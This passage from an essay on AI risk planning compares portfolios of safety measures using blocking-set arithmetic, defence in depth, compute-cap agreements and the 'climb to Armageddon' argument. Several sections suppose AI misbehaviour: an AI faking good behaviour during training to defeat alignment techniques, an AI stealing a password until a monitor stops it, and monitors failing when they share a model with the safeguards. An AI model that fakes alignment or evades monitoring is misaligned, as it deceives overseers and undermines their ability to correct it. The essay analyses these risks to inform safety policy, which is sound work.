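- x(E) + x(S) + x(D) ≥ 1
- x(W) + x(S) + x(D) ≥ 1

Each constraint covers one minimal cut set and requires the planner to prevent at least one event in it. An unnecessary measure adds cost, so the cheapest solution is always a minimal blocking set. {D} costs 8, {C, E, W} costs 12 and {S} costs 20, so the planner should choose {D}, even though C, E and W are each cheaper than D.

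A cautious planner might want two blocks on every route in case one fails, which means replacing each 1 on the right-hand side with a 2. The cheapest solution is then {C, E, W, D}, which costs 20. The set {S} costs the same but blocks each route only once.

### Small budgets and partial blocks

If the planner can't afford a complete blocking set, the aim is to remove as much risk as possible for the money.

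| Budget | Best purchase | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | 39% |
| 7 | C and W | 72% |
| 8 | D | 100% |

Raising the budget from 7 to 8 changes the best purchase from C and W to D. A planner who had already bought C and W would have to pay another 5 for E to close the last route, for a total of 12, while one who had waited could have bought D for 8. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, tested this kind of planning on the airlock of a nuclear power station. For the same cost, comparing whole portfolios left considerably less risk than choosing measures by their importance scores.

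Partial measures can also work well. Halving the probabilities of both S and D would reduce the risk from 0.144 to 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.036. This 75 per cent cut is nearly twice what the planner would get by eliminating C, and it doesn't require near-perfect safeguards or detection.

The gain is much smaller if one AI model provides both the safeguards and the monitoring. In the earlier version with this common cause, the model failed with probability 0.2 and the total risk was 0.198. Suppose the planner halves every other cause of S and D but leaves the shared model alone:

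P(S and D) = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125 × 0.1875) ≈ 0.219

The total risk is then about 0.158, a cut of only 20 per cent. The planner should deal with the shared model first, for example by having an unrelated system do the monitoring.

### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail a tenth of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together a tenth of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

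To see which is closer to the truth, they checked seven techniques for aligning AI against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three techniques that are cheap to use today share five of these weaknesses. One has people rate a model's answers, another has an AI rate them, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail if, for example, an AI learned to fake good behaviour early in training, or if judging an answer turned out to be hardly easier than producing one.

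Choosing techniques so that at least one withstands each condition is another hitting-set problem. Dung and Mai rate only one of the seven techniques as avoiding the danger that an AI will behave well in training and badly in new situations, so any complete selection must include it. That technique is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Adding representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, would cover the other six conditions.

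That pair would work less well in practice than its ratings suggest. One of the seven conditions is that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, and Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than its competitors for some time. Representation engineering demands little of developers, but adding it wouldn't make Scientist AI more competitive. If developers skipped Scientist AI, they would be left with a technique that an AI could defeat by faking good behaviour. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the ratings rest mostly on argument rather than experiment.

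*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 AI models and three programming languages, wrote 48 versions of the same program, many of which shared failures. The paper also cites findings that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Buying the safeguards from one company and the monitor from another may therefore provide less independence than a planner would expect.

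Measures of different kinds are less likely to fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends combining technical, organisational and societal measures, including some that don't involve the AI model. For example, controls on the materials for a biological weapon can still work after a model's safeguards have failed.

### Blocking the harm and keeping the benefits

Biologists who redesign cells face a similar choice. They want to stop a cell from making an unwanted product without killing it. Hädicke and Klamt therefore introduced *constrained minimal cut sets*, which block the unwanted function while preserving wanted ones. In the terms used for fault trees, these are blocking sets with a side condition. Jungreuthmayer, Nair and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison and improvement of algorithms for computing minimal cut sets*, give two requirements for an intervention I:

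- I contains at least one reaction from every unwanted pathway.
- At least n of the wanted pathways contain no reaction from I, so they survive.

I must contain no smaller set that is enough to block the unwanted pathways. The second requirement rules out removing some reactions. If there are five wanted pathways and at least three must survive, a reaction that three of them use has to stay, because removing it would leave only two.

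Klamt and colleagues apply the idea to the small network with eight ways to stop a product. If the cell must still be able to make a second product, only four of the eight remain. Cutting off the cell's food supply is ruled out because it stops everything else along with the unwanted product. Giving up advanced AI altogether would have the same drawback.

A planner can use the same test on the five-event example by asking what each measure would destroy if someone applied it bluntly.

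| Event to prevent | Blunt measure | What people would lose | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Withhold large numbers of chips | Widespread use of AI | Limit large training runs |
| E | Ban research on efficient methods | Cheap AI for small laboratories | Restrict research on more capable general-purpose models |
| W | Stop all sharing of models | Independent research and competition | Protect only dangerous models |
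| D | Monitor everyone | Privacy | Monitor large groups of chips |
| S | Require strong safeguards | Little, in this example | None needed |

With only the blunt measures, a planner who insisted on privacy would have to reject {D} and choose {C, E, W}, raising the cost from 8 to 12. One who wanted to protect everything in the third column would need {S}, which costs 20. The narrower measures may avoid some of this cost, but only if they still close the routes. For example, monitoring large clusters of chips won't detect a group that uses a stolen model on a few chips.

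Avoiding a concentration of power is harder to write down as a constraint, because it depends on who runs a measure as well as what the measure blocks. If one agency licensed every chip and inspected every training run, it might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also favour its own government or a few companies. A planner could rule out any measure that gives one body this much control without independent inspection of that body. Requiring this inspection might make the measure slower or more expensive.

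### One strong chokepoint or several layers

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving any of the three halves p, so a planner should ask which one the available money could halve the most times.

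It is often best to spread the money across layers, because the cheapest improvements to each layer run out. Suppose the first unit spent on a layer cuts its chance of failure by half, the second cuts what remains by a quarter, and the third by an eighth. Spending three units on one layer would reduce p by 67 per cent, while spending one unit on each of three layers would reduce it by 87.5 per cent.

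A layer of defence may also be useless against a particular risk. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Which layers help also depends on the AI risk. Shelters might protect some people from an engineered pandemic, but an AI that was deliberately trying to kill everyone could anticipate where people would hide, so someone who expects that kind of catastrophe has good reason to concentrate on prevention.

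Layers can also interfere with one another, which the formula leaves out. Travel restrictions during a pandemic slow its spread but may also slow research on a treatment. One disaster may weaken the defences against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. The airport was so congested that planes had to taxi on the runway used for take-off.

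Blocking a single chokepoint looks better when there is good evidence that every route to the harm needs the same condition, when that condition has no quick substitutes, and when it is possible to verify that the block is working. It also looks better if later layers of defence are almost certain to fail. Using several layers looks better when the routes have little in common, when every available block is only partly effective, or when the fault tree is probably incomplete.

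Suppose one block stops 99 per cent of the mapped risk, but a tenth of the total risk comes from unmapped routes. About 11 per cent of the total risk remains. Three independent layers that each fail 30 per cent of the time would leave only 2.7 per cent, if they worked equally well against the unmapped routes. But if there were a 10 per cent chance of a common cause defeating all three, and each still failed 30 per cent of the time overall, they would also leave about 11 per cent. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the risk is unmapped and how likely the layers are to fail together, and nobody knows either figure well for AI.

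### Joining compute caps to limits on research

Researchers at MIRI have proposed an international agreement that is meant to close several routes at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that enforces these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for several existing models.
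- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring.

People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The agreement is a constrained blocking set in spirit, since it tries to preserve many of the benefits of AI.

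The limits on research are there because a cap on training alone would leave developers free to look for substitute methods that need less computation. Scher and colleagues worry about steady improvement, sudden jumps like the transformer (worth about two years of ordinary progress, by one estimate), and entirely new approaches that might need few chips.

In the five-event example, an early worldwide cap cut the risk by 51 per cent after developers had adapted by finding more efficient methods. If limits on research also held E to 0.05, the cut would be 93 per cent. The limits would also make the cap last longer. If they slowed yearly improvement in methods from a factor of 3 to 1.2, a hundredfold margin would last 25 years instead of about four.

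Research is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews, whistleblower programmes and a list of approved training methods, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett, a co-author, acknowledges in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that limits on human researchers would achieve far less once AI could do the research.

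The agreement's cap and research limits could also fail in the same country at the same time. As Barnett points out, a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may keep them out of its secret research programmes too.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three other scenarios.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
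|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop advanced AI development together, and eventually do so | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the American government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies carry on much as they do now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

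Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgement of two authors who favour a halt. The two list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt but don't estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. The low ratings therefore apply to a halt that works. A government deciding whether to pursue one also needs to know what would happen if the attempt failed.

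Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their proposed agreement would also give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

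Their main answer is that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify these costs. An agreement that halved that risk would remove five percentage points, but someone who put the risk at 0.1 per cent would expect a hundredth of that benefit for the same costs. So the dispute over costs is largely about the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues open their case with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book doesn't provide the evidence its title calls for.

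Others may fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This argument is convincing only if you expect superintelligence fairly soon, and even then the tracking could do harm. To limit the danger, Scher and colleagues suggest shared control among countries, narrow legal powers and transparency.

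### Could preventing small failures make a later one worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a different objection to safety measures in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will only help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so it would be kinder not to give it to her.

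The corresponding argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen, meaning one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise, though they think the argument is hard to answer.

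Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly safety improves. If the chance of failure stayed at 1 per cent a year, a failure within 300 years would be 95 per cent likely. But if it started at 10 per cent and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would be about 19 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because it always relies on fallible people and devices. They also argue that getting close to perfect safety requires ever finer control, which isn't needed to cause damage. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't establish that a catastrophic one is certain.

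The third premise is true of only some measures. A reader of a LessWrong post about the paper objected that it overlooks pausing, which many people worried about AI consider the central safety measure. Unlike chalk, a pause or a cap on training keeps the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues do say that their argument might support bans on some research and restrictions on hardware. They also accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea even if they helped the climber get higher, because she could grab them as she fell. A monitoring system that makes failures rarer and less damaging could work the same way.

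The climber's fall also ends her climb, while an AI accident may not stop anyone from building more powerful AI. Suppose a safety measure would prevent an accident that kills 10,000 people, and that a later disaster might kill a million. If the accident wouldn't affect the chance of the later disaster, the measure saves 10,000 lives. But the accident might frighten governments into acting and so lower that chance. Each percentage point of reduction would save 10,000 lives in expectation, so the measure does more harm than good if the accident would lower the chance by more than one percentage point, assuming that the measure has no other effect on the later disaster.

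That threshold is low, and it would be lower still for a disaster that killed everyone. But the same arithmetic can favour the measure, because reducing the chance of the later disaster by even 1 percentage point would also save 10,000 lives. An accident might weaken the defences against later disasters, or start a race to build military AI. Past disasters are no clear guide, since responses to nuclear accidents and air pollution differed.

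People can also learn from an accident that a safety measure prevented, if they hear about it. If a company's monitor stops an AI system from stealing a password and nobody outside the company finds out, the company may build a more powerful system without anyone questioning it. Regulators could require developers to report such near misses and explain what would have happened if the monitor had failed.
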